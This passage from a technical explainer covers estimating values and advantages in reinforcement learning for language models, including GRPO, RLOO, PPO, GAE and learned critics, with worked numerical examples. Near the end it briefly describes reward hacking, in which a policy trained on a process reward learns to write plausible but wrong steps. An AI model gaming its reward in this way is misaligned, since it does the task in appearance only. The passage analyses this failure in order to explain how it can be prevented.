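Estimates from sampled continuations also assume that feeding a prefix back into the model restores the state the model was in when it first wrote that prefix. While a transformer writes, it stores intermediate results for each token in a *KV cache*, which it reads when computing later tokens. The results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so *Can I Buy Your KV Cache?* (2026) argues that processing the same prefix again recreates the same cache, apart from rounding differences. These occur because computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the result slightly, and the order depends on how the software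 groups its work.

Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how these rounding differences affect estimates for single tokens. Matteson used grade-school mathematics problems and chose tokens where the model's two most likely choices had similar probabilities. At each one, Matteson sampled continuations after the token the model had chosen and after the best alternative, then subtracted one average reward from the other. Matteson did this twice from the stored cache and once by feeding the text back in, with the same random seeds each time.

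In the main experiment, with four continuations per choice, feeding the text back in changed the estimate's sign (positive, negative or zero) in 33.8% of the cases where at least one run showed a difference. Repeating the run from the cache changed it in 15.1%. Most changes were between zero and a non-zero estimate, and only 3.9% of cases switched between positive and negative. When Matteson repeated the test with software whose rounding does not depend on the grouping, all the differences disappeared.

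These results mostly reflect the noise in estimates from four continuations. A rounding difference can change one sampled token, after which the rest of the continuation is effectively a new sample. The average shift was −0.011, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.029 to +0.006. This is consistent with no bias, but also with a bias of 0.01 or 0.02, which may be as large as many token advantages.

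For some architectures, the text is not enough to restore the model's state, even with perfect arithmetic. The model in *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) passes a hidden state that is not part of the text from each generated token to the next. Three passes over the text recover the cache with errors of about 1.2%. Restoring the state is harder for agents that use tools or websites, because their outcomes also depend on files, web pages and other things outside the model. Zhang proves that comparing continuations gives an unbiased estimate of an action's effect if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same rules. Without that restoration, the text, actions and rewards may not determine whether an action helped or hurt.

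### Group baselines

RLOO and GRPO avoid the extra computation of sampling from every prefix. They sample responses only from the prompt, and training can use all of these responses in the gradient.

In RLOO, which Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied to language models, the baseline for response i is the average reward of the other K − 1 responses:

b_i = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

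This is a Monte Carlo estimate of the prompt's value. It leaves out the response's own reward, so it meets the independence condition for baselines and keeps the gradient unbiased.

GRPO subtracts the mean m of all K rewards, including the response's own. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, used 64 responses per question. Including the response's own reward breaks the independence condition, but the effect is only a constant factor. The K rewards add up to R_i + (K − 1)b_i, so

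m = (R_i + (K − 1)b_i) / K

R_i − m = ((K − 1)/K) × (R_i − b_i)

Suppose four responses receive the rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the group mean gives the successful response an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. The leave-one-out baseline gives them 1 and −1/3. Each group-mean advantage is 3/4 of the leave-one-out advantage. With K responses, subtracting the group mean therefore makes the expected gradient (K − 1)/K times the true one, as *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) also derives for binary rewards. A slightly higher learning rate makes up for the difference.

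Both methods estimate only the value of the prompt. In the three-token example, the baseline averages 0.352 throughout the response, while the value rises to 0.64 after *b* and 1 after *bb*. The gradient is unbiased with such a baseline, but one that follows these changes can remove more noise. Ahmadian and colleagues nevertheless argue that modelling partial responses is unnecessary when only complete responses receive a reward.

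A group baseline is also noisy. The table gives the exact variance of the leave-one-out gradient estimate in the three-token example, multiplied by the group size for comparison with the earlier figures for one response.

| Baseline | Variance per response |
|---|---|
| None | 0.272 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 2 | 0.369 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 4 | 0.180 |
| Leave-one-out, group of 8 | 0.126 |
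| Leave-one-out, group of 64 | 0.090 |
| Exact value of the prompt | 0.086 |
| Exact value of each prefix | 0.036 |

In this example, a group of two responses is worse than no baseline, and a group of 64 is nearly as good as knowing the prompt's value exactly. Larger groups cannot get below 0.086, because more responses only improve the estimate of that value.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

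The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. With binary rewards and k successes among K responses, this standard deviation is √(k(K − k))/K. For groups of eight, the advantages are:

| Successes | Success, not divided | Failure, not divided | Success, divided | Failure, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +0.875 | −0.125 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
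| 4 of 8 | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.125 | −0.875 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Division enlarges every advantage, most of all in groups where nearly all the responses had the same result. The update for a single prompt still points in the right direction on average, but division changes the weight of one prompt relative to another, so training no longer maximises the average success rate.

Bay and Yearick (2026) calculate how dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards weights different prompts in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For a prompt with success rate p and a large group, the division multiplies the gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 4.6 at p = 0.05, so the same small gain in success rate counts about 2.3 times as much on the harder prompt. Training then maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average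 of p. The effect is weaker in small groups, which often contain no success on hard prompts. According to their figures for groups of eight, the harder prompt counts only about 1.3 times as much.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division. Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each response's contribution by its length, because that division reduced the penalty per token for long wrong answers. Its advantage is R_i − m, which equals RLOO's up to the constant factor. Whether the difficulty weighting is harmful depends on the goal, since a developer may want to put extra weight on hard problems.

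With or without the division, a group in which all rewards are equal contributes nothing to the gradient. The probability of this is p^K + (1 − p)^K. Bay and Yearick applied the formula to 215,608 mathematics problems, each with 64 recorded attempts by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They found that 44% of groups of eight and 17% of groups of 64 would contribute nothing. These groups do not bias the RLOO gradient, because the other groups make up for them on average, but the model still has to generate all their responses.

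### Using the probabilities of the tokens not chosen

A plain Monte Carlo estimate uses only the reward of each sampled response. To generate each response, the model also computed the probability of every possible next token at every position. Re and colleagues use these probabilities to reduce the variance of the estimate.

Their method needs a *potential*, which is any function φ that assigns a number to each prefix. For a finished response, set φ equal to the reward. Let s₁ be the prompt and s_t the prefix before token t. The reward is then the potential of the prompt plus all the changes along the response:

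R = φ(s₁) + Σ_t [φ(s_{t+1}) − φ(s_t)]

The changes are random because the next token is random. But the next-token probabilities are available, so the average potential one token later can be computed exactly:

φ̄(s) = Σ_y π(y|s) φ(sy)

The potential estimator replaces each φ(s_{t+1}) with this average:

V̂ = φ(s₁) + Σ_t [φ̄(s_t) − φ(s_t)]

With several responses, we average the results. The estimator is unbiased for any fixed potential, provided the changes have a finite total on average. Given the prefix s_t, the potential φ(s_{t+1}) has mean φ̄(s_t), so replacing one with the other leaves the expectation of each term unchanged, and the expectation of the sum is still the expected reward.

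The best potential is the value function. If φ = V, then φ̄(s) = Σ_y π(y|s) V(sy), which equals V(s) by the recursion that defines values. Every bracket in the sum is then zero, so the estimate is exactly V(s₁) for every response and has zero variance.

This works because the advantages along a response add up to R − V(s₁), which is the error of a one-sample estimate. With the true values, the potential estimator subtracts exactly this sum.

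Taken literally, the result is circular, because anyone who knew V would already have the answer. Its use lies in what happens when φ is only close to V. In the three-token example, suppose someone computes the potential as if the policy chose *b* with probability 0.5, although the real probability is 0.4. A critic trained on an older policy might make this kind of mistake. The potential is then 0.5 at the start, 0.75 after *b*, 0.25 after *a*, 0.5 after *ab* or *ba*, 1 after *bb* and 0 after *aa*. For a response that begins with *ba*, the estimate is

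0.5 + (0.45 − 0.5) + (0.7 − 0.75) + (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.30

Responses that begin with *ab* also give 0.30, and those that begin with *aa* or *bb* give 0.40. The mean is 0.48 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.40 = 0.352, which is correct even though the potential assigned the prompt a value of 0.5. The variance is 0.0025, compared with 0.228 for the plain reward, so one response scored this way estimates the mean about as precisely as 90 plain rewards.

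A poor potential can also make the estimate worse. If all responses receive the same reward, plain sampling has no variance, and a potential that differs between prefixes can only add variance. Re and colleagues used such a case to refute an earlier theorem that a related estimator never does worse than plain sampling. As a safeguard, they mix the potential estimate with the plain one. With the best mixing proportion, the combined estimate never has higher variance than plain sampling, but in practice that proportion has to be estimated from data.

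They tested potentials on several quantities, from simple formulas to predictors trained on samples:

| Quantity estimated | Potential | Variance relative to the comparison method |
|---|---|---|
| Losses and divergences, 56 combinations | The part of the sum already known from the prefix | 0.06 to 0.99 |
| Frequency of a given phrase | Expected number of occurrences that start within the prefix | Median 0.012, adjusted for compute |
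| Probability of detecting a watermark | Binomial formula with one fitted parameter | Median 0.64 |
| Probability that a readability score falls in a given range | Predictor trained on samples | Median 0.88 |

The first row includes the divergence between a policy and its reference model, which many RLHF recipes penalise. The gains there were largest when the two models were similar. For successive versions of Google's Gemma 2 model, one response was as informative as 9 to 17 from plain sampling. But plain sampling did better on 1.5% of prompts overall, and on 12.3% of those for another model, Tülu 3.

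The phrase experiment shows how the potential estimator helps with rare events. Plain sampling counts a phrase only when it appears, and no phrase of seven or more tokens appeared in four million GPT-2 samples. The potential estimator instead computes, at each position, the probability that the phrase would come next, so every sample contributes to the estimate.

Watermark detection closely resembles the three-token example. The watermark makes the model favour a changing set of "green" tokens, and the detector checks whether a text contains enough of them. The potential treats each remaining token as green with the same fixed probability, which is only roughly true. When the chance of detection was between 0.1% and 50%, the potential still removed a median of 44% of the variance.

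The readability experiment is the closest to a critic, because its potentials came from predictors that learned to forecast the outcome from a prefix. The gain was only 12%, but the comparison method was already a specialised form of importance sampling, and matching that gain would have taken about 900,000 more texts. To avoid bias, Re and colleagues trained each predictor on one part of the samples and applied it to another. None of the experiments estimated a model's success rate on reasoning problems, so the size of the gain there is unknown.

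The estimator would also take a lot of compute with a critic the size of a language model. Computing φ̄(s) requires the potential after every possible next token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens means up to 100,000 critic predictions at each position. Policy-gradient training normally makes only one prediction per prefix and subtracts it from the reward as a baseline. This removes less noise than the full estimator, but both methods work better the closer the critic's predictions are to V.

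Training such a predictor requires no extra sampling. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) point out in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* that the final reward of a response is an unbiased sample of the value of each of its prefixes. A single sample is a noisy estimate of a prefix's value, but a network can combine the rewards of many similar prefixes.

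## How a learned critic works, and the bias and variance it brings

A critic is usually a copy of a language model with a different final layer. A language model turns each token of its input into a *hidden state*, a list of a few thousand numbers that depends on all the text up to that token. Its final layer converts the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. In a standard critic, as Shan and colleagues describe it, a linear layer with a single output replaces that layer. It multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. With a hidden state of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer goes from about 410 million weights to 4,096.

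Each hidden state depends only on the text up to its token, so one pass over a finished response gives a prediction for every prefix. For a 10,000-token response, the critic processes 10,000 tokens, while sampling nine continuations from every prefix requires generating 450 million.

According to Lambert, the standard recipe since InstructGPT, an early RLHF model from OpenAI, is to initialize the critic's weights from the reward model. Some implementations instead start from the language model before reinforcement learning and add a final layer with random weights. A reward model learned to score finished responses, so its output for half a response is not a forecast of the final score. The critic's final linear layer has no limits on its output, so it may predict 1.3 when no reward exceeds 1.

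### Learning an average from single outcomes

Write v(s) for the critic's prediction at the prefix s, to distinguish it from the true value V(s). In the simplest version, training minimises the squared error between the prediction at each prefix and the reward that the response went on to receive:

Loss = average over all prefixes of (v(s_t) − R)²

If training subtracts a penalty at each token for diverging from the starting model, the critic's target is the final reward minus the penalties on the remaining tokens.

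No target in this loss is an average. Each one is the outcome of a single response, usually 0 or 1. Still, the prediction that minimises the expected loss is the true value. For a fixed prefix s, adding and subtracting V(s) inside the square gives

E[(v − R)² | s] = (v − V(s))² + Var(R | s)

The cross term vanishes because R − V(s) averages to zero. The variance on the right does not depend on v, so the expected loss is smallest at v = V(s).

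In the three-token example, the prefix *b* leads to success with probability 0.64. If the critic already predicts 0.64, a success raises the prediction in proportion to 0.36, and a failure lowers it in proportion to 0.64. These updates cancel on average because 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.36 × 0.64. The expected loss is 0.2304, so even a perfect critic has a loss well above zero. Squared error matters here because minimising the average absolute error would instead make the critic predict the median outcome, which is 1 for any prefix that succeeds more often than not, including *b*.

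This derivation treats each prefix separately and assumes many outcomes for each. In long responses almost every prefix occurs only once, so the critic has to generalise from similar prefixes. A batch of 500 responses of 5,000 tokens each provides 2.5 million prefix-reward pairs but only 500 independent outcomes. A large network could memorise those outcomes and still predict poorly on new responses.

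### One iteration of PPO

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) presents a method designed to take several gradient steps on each batch of data without changing the policy too much. In a language-model version, the current policy starts each iteration by generating a batch of responses, and the software stores the probability of every sampled token. The scoring procedure then assigns rewards, and the critic predicts the value of every prefix.

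The algorithm uses the rewards and predictions to compute an advantage estimate Â_t for each token and a target for the critic at each prefix. It keeps these numbers fixed while it updates the policy and the critic. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch as common. The algorithm then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates new responses.

After the first gradient step, the policy differs from the one that wrote the responses. PPO measures the difference with a ratio for each token:

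ρ_t = π(y_t|s_t) / π_old(y_t|s_t)

where π_old is the policy that wrote the batch. The policy's objective is the average over tokens of

min(ρ_t Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Â_t)

The clip function replaces any ratio below 1 − ε with 1 − ε and any ratio above 1 + ε with 1 + ε. A typical ε is 0.2. At the first step every ratio is 1, so the gradient of ρ_t Â_t is Â_t ∇log π(y_t|s_t), the ordinary policy gradient.

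Suppose a token had a probability of 0.40 when it was sampled from the policy. If its advantage is positive, the objective rises with the token's probability up to 0.48 and is flat above that. If its advantage is negative, the objective is flat below 0.32.

The minimum matters when a token's probability has moved in the wrong direction. Suppose a token has an advantage of −0.1, but updates for other tokens have raised its ratio to 1.5. The unclipped term is −0.15 and the clipped term is −0.12. The minimum is the unclipped term, which still has a gradient that lowers the token's probability. The clipped term alone would be flat here, so it would provide no gradient to correct the mistake.

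Schulman and colleagues tested the objective on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Without clipping or any other limit, the average was −0.39, mostly because of one task where training ended far below the random policy. Qi and colleagues point out that in language models, clipping holds unlikely tokens to smaller absolute increases, because the limit applies to relative change. A token with probability 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012 before clipping applies, while one at 0.5 can rise to 0.6.

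The critic's update minimizes the squared error on the same batch. Many implementations limit this update too. Lambert's example code computes the error twice, once with the new prediction and once with the new prediction clipped to within a set distance of the old one, and uses the larger error.

Training computes the advantages before updating the critic. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, explain this order with an extreme case. If the critic first fit the batch so closely that its prediction errors were all zero, every advantage estimate would also be zero and the policy would learn nothing.

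### Generalized advantage estimation

The 2015 paper also supplies the usual formula for Â_t. It starts from the change in the critic's prediction when one more token arrives, known as the *temporal-difference error*:

δ_t = v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)

For the last token, the reward replaces v(s_{t+1}), because a finished response needs no prediction. If the critic is exact, δ_t is the advantage of y_t. Using a later prediction in place of the reward is called *bootstrapping*.

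Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) adds up the errors from token t to the last token T, with weights that shrink by a factor λ between 0 and 1 at each step:

Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + … + λ^(T−t) δ_T

At λ = 0 only the first term remains. At λ = 1 all the intermediate predictions cancel:

Â_t = [v(s_{t+1}) − v(s_t)] + [v(s_{t+2}) − v(s_{t+1})] + … + [R − v(s_T)] = R − v(s_t)

This is the observed reward with the critic's prediction as a baseline. For values in between, collecting the terms shows how much of the estimate comes from the reward:

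Â_t = −v(s_t) + (1 − λ)[v(s_{t+1}) + λ v(s_{t+2}) + … + λ^(T−t−1) v(s_T)] + λ^(T−t) R

GAE therefore compares v(s_t) with a weighted average of all later predictions and the final reward. The weights add up to one.

With an exact critic, the advantage estimates for the response *bab*, which succeeds despite its harmful middle token, are:

| λ | First *b* | Middle *a* | Last *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
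| 0 | +0.288 | −0.24 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | +0.318 | +0.06 | +0.6 |
| 1 | +0.648 | +0.36 | +0.6 |

The *a* still gets credit for the success at λ = 1, but its advantage is correctly negative at λ = 0.

A lower λ removes noise from later tokens. With an exact critic, each later temporal-difference error averages to zero whatever the first token was, so it contributes variance but no information about that token. In the example, the variance of the first token's estimate is

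0.055 + 0.058λ² + 0.115λ⁴

with one term for each of the three tokens. It falls from 0.228 at λ = 1 to 0.055 at λ = 0. The reward is either 0 or 1, so this variance can never exceed 0.25, even for very long responses. Robot tasks differ because rewards accumulate at every step and their total can vary more as episodes get longer. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, use this difference to question whether training a critic for language models needs variance reduction at all.

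### When the critic is wrong

With λ = 1, an inaccurate critic leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because v(s_t) is only a baseline. With a lower λ, critic errors can change it. Let e(s) = v(s) − V(s) be the critic's error at a prefix, with zero error for finished responses. Averaging the GAE formula over everything that can happen after the token y_t gives

E[Â_t | s_t, y_t] = A(s_t, y_t) − e(s_t) + (1 − λ) E[e(s_{t+1}) + λ e(s_{t+2}) + … | s_t, y_t]

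The first term is the true advantage. The second is the same for every choice of y_t, so it drops out of the expected gradient like any other baseline. The third can differ between tokens, because they lead to different prefixes, on which the critic can have different errors. The third term is zero if λ = 1 or if the critic is exact.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.1 after *b* in the three-token example, where the true value is 0.64, and is right everywhere else. Suppose also that the first position has its own parameter, the *logit* of *b*, which sets the probability of *b* there through the logistic function. With a probability of 0.4, the expected gradient for this parameter is

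0.4 × 0.6 × Â(*b*) + 0.6 × (−0.4) × Â(*a*) = 0.24 × [Â(*b*) − Â(*a*)]

At λ = 0 the estimates are 0.1 − 0.352 = −0.252 for *b* and 0.16 − 0.352 = −0.192 for *a*. The gradient is 0.24 × (−0.06) = −0.0144, so training makes *b* less likely even though it is the better token. At λ = 1 the estimates average +0.288 for *b* and −0.192 for *a*, and the gradient is +0.1152, which is correct. For λ between 0 and 1, the gradient is −0.0144 + 0.1296λ, which is positive when λ exceeds 1/9.

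If all three positions share one parameter, as they did earlier, the gradients from the second and third positions stay correct. The wrong prediction serves only as a baseline at the second position, and the third position doesn't use it. The totals are:

| λ | First token's contribution | Expected gradient | Variance from one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.0144 | 0.216 | 0.040 |
| 0.5 | +0.0504 | 0.281 | 0.054 |
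| 1 | +0.1152 | 0.346 | 0.089 |

At λ = 1, the wrong prediction raises the variance from 0.036, the figure for an exact critic, to 0.089. This is slightly more than the 0.086 obtained by using the prompt's value as the baseline for every token, so one bad prediction cancels all the benefit of tracking the value through the response. The estimate is still correct on average.

The best λ depends on the number of responses, because more responses reduce the variance but not the bias. The expected squared error of the gradient estimate is the squared bias plus the variance divided by the number of responses. With three responses, it is 0.030 at λ = 0, 0.022 at λ = 0.5 and 0.030 at λ = 1. With 100 responses, it is 0.017, 0.005 and 0.001 at the same values of λ. Schulman and colleagues (2015) call bias "more pernicious" than variance because it can lead training to a poor policy even with unlimited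 data.

Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, measured both effects in simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes. They describe each method with two numbers. The *alignment* c is the cosine of the angle between the method's average gradient and the true one, so 1 means the same direction. The *noise scale* ν is the gradient's variance divided by the squared length of its average. A batch of B episodes then has an expected cosine with the true gradient of about

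c / √(1 + ν/B)

A larger batch reduces the effect of ν, but the predicted cosine can't exceed c. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the formula matched the measured cosines with a median error of 0.003. Methods that bootstrapped from a critic always had lower alignment than a group baseline, and had a lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. The most heavily bootstrapped version lost more alignment as training went on. The policies were small two-layer networks, so these effect sizes may not carry over to language models.

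### Does an arbitrary value function add bias?

An arbitrary value function can bias the policy gradient when λ is below 1, because GAE then bootstraps from its predictions. Yuan and colleagues appear to contradict this, writing that an arbitrary value function adds no bias to the gradient, whatever the λ. In their proof, they write Â_t as a weighted average of returns minus v(s_t), and correctly drop v(s_t) as a baseline. But for λ below 1, the remaining returns still contain v(s_{t+1}), v(s_{t+2}) and so on. The three-token example is a counterexample to their claim, because its gradient at λ = 0 is 0.216 instead of 0.346.

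The mistake does not undermine their practical proposal, which is to use one λ for the policy's advantages and another for the critic's training targets. The bias in the policy gradient depends on how wrong the critic is, not on the λ used to train it, and a critic trained on λ = 1 targets may well be more accurate. For the policy's λ, Yuan and colleagues recommend a value from 0.95 to just below 1, based on their training runs, while Venkatraman and colleagues advise against lowering it because of the bias.

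*SeeUPO* (2026) bounds how far a GAE advantage can be off on average. The bound is the critic's largest error multiplied by

(1 + γ − 2γλ) / (1 − γλ)

where γ is the discount factor for later rewards. The paper concludes that a larger λ makes the estimate less sensitive to critic errors. Without discounting, as in most language-model training, γ = 1 and the factor equals 2 for every λ below 1, so the bound cannot distinguish λ = 0.5 from λ = 0.999. The error formula above gives a sharper factor of 2 − λ^(T−t) for a response of fixed length. One unit of this comes from e(s_t), which does not affect the expected gradient. The part that can affect it is therefore at most 1 − λ^(T−t) times the largest error, which is small near the end of a response and close to the full error far from it.

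Some large errors do little harm. If the critic is too high by 0.1 on every unfinished prefix and all responses have the same length, each possible next token gets the same undeserved bonus, and the bonuses cancel. If lengths vary, they don't cancel, because a token that ends the response receives the actual reward, while a token that continues it leads to a prefix whose prediction is 0.1 too high. The update then favours longer responses. A critic that is too low on unfinished text favours shorter ones, which fits what Yuan and colleagues saw. When their critics started from a reward model, the predictions were too low early in the response, and the responses became shorter.

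### What happens in long responses

In GAE, the final reward has a direct weight of λ^(T−t) in the advantage of token t. The common setting λ = 0.95, which comes from robot control and video games, gives the reward a weight of about 0.006 at 100 tokens before the end and about 5 × 10^−23 at 1,000 tokens before the end. At λ = 0.99, the weight at 1,000 tokens is about 4 × 10^−5. At these settings, the advantage estimates for most tokens in a long response depend almost entirely on the critic.

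If the critic were exact, the tiny direct weight on the final reward would not matter, because the critic's predictions would already equal the expected reward. A more serious problem arises when the critic's training targets use λ below 1. Each target is then Â_t + v(s_t), the same weighted average of later predictions and the final reward. Early in a long response, the critic therefore learns to match its own predictions a few tokens later, and information about the actual reward has to pass backwards through the response over many rounds of training. Setting λ = 1 avoids this because the target is R for every prefix.

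Targets of this kind also make *explained variance*, a common diagnostic, misleading. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the targets that the critic's predictions account for, and it equals 1 for a perfect match. Qi and colleagues trained a critic on targets with λ = 0.99 and saw its explained variance quickly approach 1 while the policy's training remained unstable. The targets consisted largely of the critic's earlier predictions, so they were easy to match, and a close match was little evidence that the critic predicted the real rewards well.

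*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, addresses the policy's side of the problem by making λ depend on the length of the response. The weights 1, λ, λ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is roughly the number of later tokens that GAE takes into account. At λ = 0.95 this is 20 tokens, whether the response has 100 tokens or 10,000. *VAPO* instead makes it proportional to the length L:

1/(1 − λ) = αL, so λ = 1 − 1/(αL)

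The constant α controls how far GAE looks ahead. For the first token of a response, the final reward has the weight

(1 − 1/(αL))^(L−1) ≈ e^(−1/α)

which hardly depends on the length. The last column of the table averages the reward's weight over all tokens of a long response.

| α | λ for 1,000 tokens | λ for 10,000 tokens | Reward's weight at the first token | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
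| 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.998 | 2 × 10^−9 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 4.5 × 10^−5 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9975 | 0.99975 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.9998 | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| 1.5 | 0.9993 | 0.99993 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

A fixed λ of 0.95 gives the observed reward an average weight of only 0.002 over 10,000 tokens. *VAPO* used α = 0.05, which still leaves the first tokens almost entirely dependent on the critic. Later work uses a larger α to give the observed reward more weight. Qi and colleagues chose 0.4, while *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Li²SAO* (2026) both use 1.5. The formula gives a positive λ only if αL is greater than 1. At α = 0.05, a response of fewer than 20 tokens would get a negative λ, which *Li²SAO* avoids by restricting λ to the range from 0 to 1.

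Agents that use tools need another adjustment, because their transcripts mix the policy's tokens with outside text, such as a program's output. The policy did not choose the outside text, so those tokens have no advantages to estimate. Hou and colleagues skip them in GAE by linking the last token of one action directly to the first token of the next. This also keeps long tool outputs from shrinking the reward's weight in the advantage estimates for earlier tokens. At λ = 0.999, counting a 2,000-token file listing would reduce that weight by a factor of about 7 for every token before the listing.

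Longer completions can also make the gradient noisier. Wei and colleagues prove that for rewards between 0 and 1, the variance of the plain policy gradient without a baseline is at most proportional to the number of tokens. The gradient is the reward times a sum of scores, one per token. Scores of different tokens are uncorrelated, so the expected squared norm of their sum grows in proportion to the number of tokens, and multiplying by a reward between 0 and 1 cannot increase it.

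### A target that moves during training

The value of a prefix depends on the policy. When PPO changes the policy, the true values of all prefixes change, and the critic has to learn them again. In the three-token example, suppose training raises the probability of *b* from 0.4 to 0.5. The value of the prompt rises from 0.352 to 0.5, the value after *b* from 0.64 to 0.75, and the value after *a* from 0.16 to 0.25. If the critic was exact before the update, its estimates are now too low for all three prefixes.

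The bias in the gradient can be much smaller than the critic's errors. At λ = 0, the gradient for the first position is now 0.25 times the difference between the predictions after *b* and after *a*. The outdated critic gives 0.25 × (0.64 − 0.16) = 0.12, and the correct gradient is 0.25 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.125. The critic is off by 0.11 after *b* and 0.09 after *a*, but most of this error cancels when one prediction is subtracted from the other. The bias would be larger if the policy had improved much more after one token than after the other.

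Hou and colleagues see this mutual dependence as the main source of instability when training on one response per prompt. An inaccurate critic produces noisy advantages, which lead to damaging policy updates, and those updates change the values the critic is learning. Hou and colleagues update the critic twice for every policy update so that it can track these changes.

The problem grows when generation and training run at the same time, as in many systems for long tasks. The policy changes before a response is complete, so training uses responses from an older policy, a situation that *COPC* (2026) studies. In *Li²SAO*, an unfinished response continues under the new policy when one becomes available, so a single response may contain tokens from several versions of the policy. Its reward is an unbiased sample of the value under that mixture, not under any one version. PPO's ratio corrects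 for the changed probability of one token, but not for changes in the probabilities of the later tokens that led to the reward.

### Critics and process rewards

A *process reward* also assigns numbers to unfinished responses, and it may come from a similar network. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, and training adds these scores to the final reward, so the policy maximises the sum rather than the final reward alone. Suppose each step that looks correct adds 0.3 and a correct final answer adds 1. A correct solution in three steps then receives 1.9, while a wrong solution with ten plausible steps receives 3, so a policy that maximises this total learns to write plausible steps.

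A critic's prediction may rise just as much over those ten steps. But at λ = 1 its predictions serve only as baselines, so the objective is still the expected final reward. The changes in prediction always add up to R − v(s₁), where R is the final reward and s₁ is the prompt, so any rise during the response is offset by the end. If the answer is wrong, writing ten more plausible steps does not change that total. Shan and colleagues therefore consider critics resistant to *reward hacking*, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward instead of doing the task.

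The 2015 GAE paper makes the connection precise through *reward shaping*, which means adding intermediate rewards to help learning. Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that the best policy stays the same if each added reward is the change in some function of the state. The critic's temporal-difference errors have this form, and GAE is their sum with a discount of λ per token. A process reward can have it too, for instance if it rewards the change in the estimated probability of success instead of each good-looking step.

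The protection is weaker when λ is below 1. The discount makes the drop at the end of the response count for less in the advantages of early tokens, so a critic that overrates plausible steps pushes the policy towards writing them. But unlike a fixed process reward model, the critic keeps training on the current policy's rewards. If the policy writes more solutions that are plausible but wrong, the critic trains on more of these failures and should learn to lower its predictions.

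## Measurements of trained critics against repeated sampling

Researchers can check a critic directly by sampling many continuations from a few thousand prefixes, though doing so for every prefix of every training response would take too much compute. They save the policy and its critic partway through training and take prefixes from the policy's own responses. The saved policy then completes each prefix a hundred times or more, and researchers compare the critic's prediction with the average reward.

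Kazemnejad and colleagues were the first to compare a trained critic's values with estimates from repeated sampling, using 256 continuations from each reasoning step. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) and *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) report similar comparisons with newer models and responses of up to 8,192 tokens. All three studies used mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the value of a prefix is the policy's chance of getting the answer right from there.

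### How close the predictions are

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared critics with repeated sampling in training by developing VinePPO, a version of PPO that replaces the critic with sampled value estimates. VinePPO splits each response into reasoning steps, samples K = 9 continuations from the start of each step, and uses their average reward as the value at that point. Every token in a step receives the same advantage, which is the change in this average over the step. The rest of the algorithm and its settings are the same as for PPO.

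One example gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The right approach is to find the x for which f(x) = 4. The model instead proposes setting x = 4, and that step gets an advantage of −0.6. An accurate critic's value estimate would drop by the same amount at that step. The later steps get an advantage of 0 because they only carry out the mistaken plan.

To test PPO's critic, Kazemnejad and colleagues trained DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH dataset and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of the 256-sample reference. The critic's accuracy rose gradually from a low start to 65%, while the accuracy of the nine-continuation averages stayed between 70% and 90% throughout training. Many of the critic's errors were large. It gave high predictions for prefixes that almost never led to a correct answer, and low predictions for prefixes that almost always did.

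Those percentages also show that many of the prefixes were easy to judge. An average of nine rewards can only be a multiple of 1/9, so if the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible averages are 4/9 and 5/9, both more than 0.05 away. For any true value between 0.05 and 0.95, the chance that the average lands within 0.05 of it is below 40%. To reach 70% overall, roughly half or more of the prefixes must have had values within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The critic's 65% therefore includes many prefixes from which the policy was almost certain to succeed or fail.

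The critic's average error also grew along the response. Late in training it was between about 0.06 and 0.10, with the larger errors towards the end of the solution, while the error of the sampled averages fell from about 0.03 to nearly zero. The sampled averages improve because the outcome becomes more certain, which lowers the variance V(1 − V)/K. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that the critic does worse on later steps because they are more varied, whereas early steps resemble the training data and allow memorisation. A simpler possible explanation is that true values move towards 0 or 1 as a solution progresses, so a critic whose predictions hardly move would have growing errors even if it handled all text equally well.

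### High explained variance with chance-level ranking

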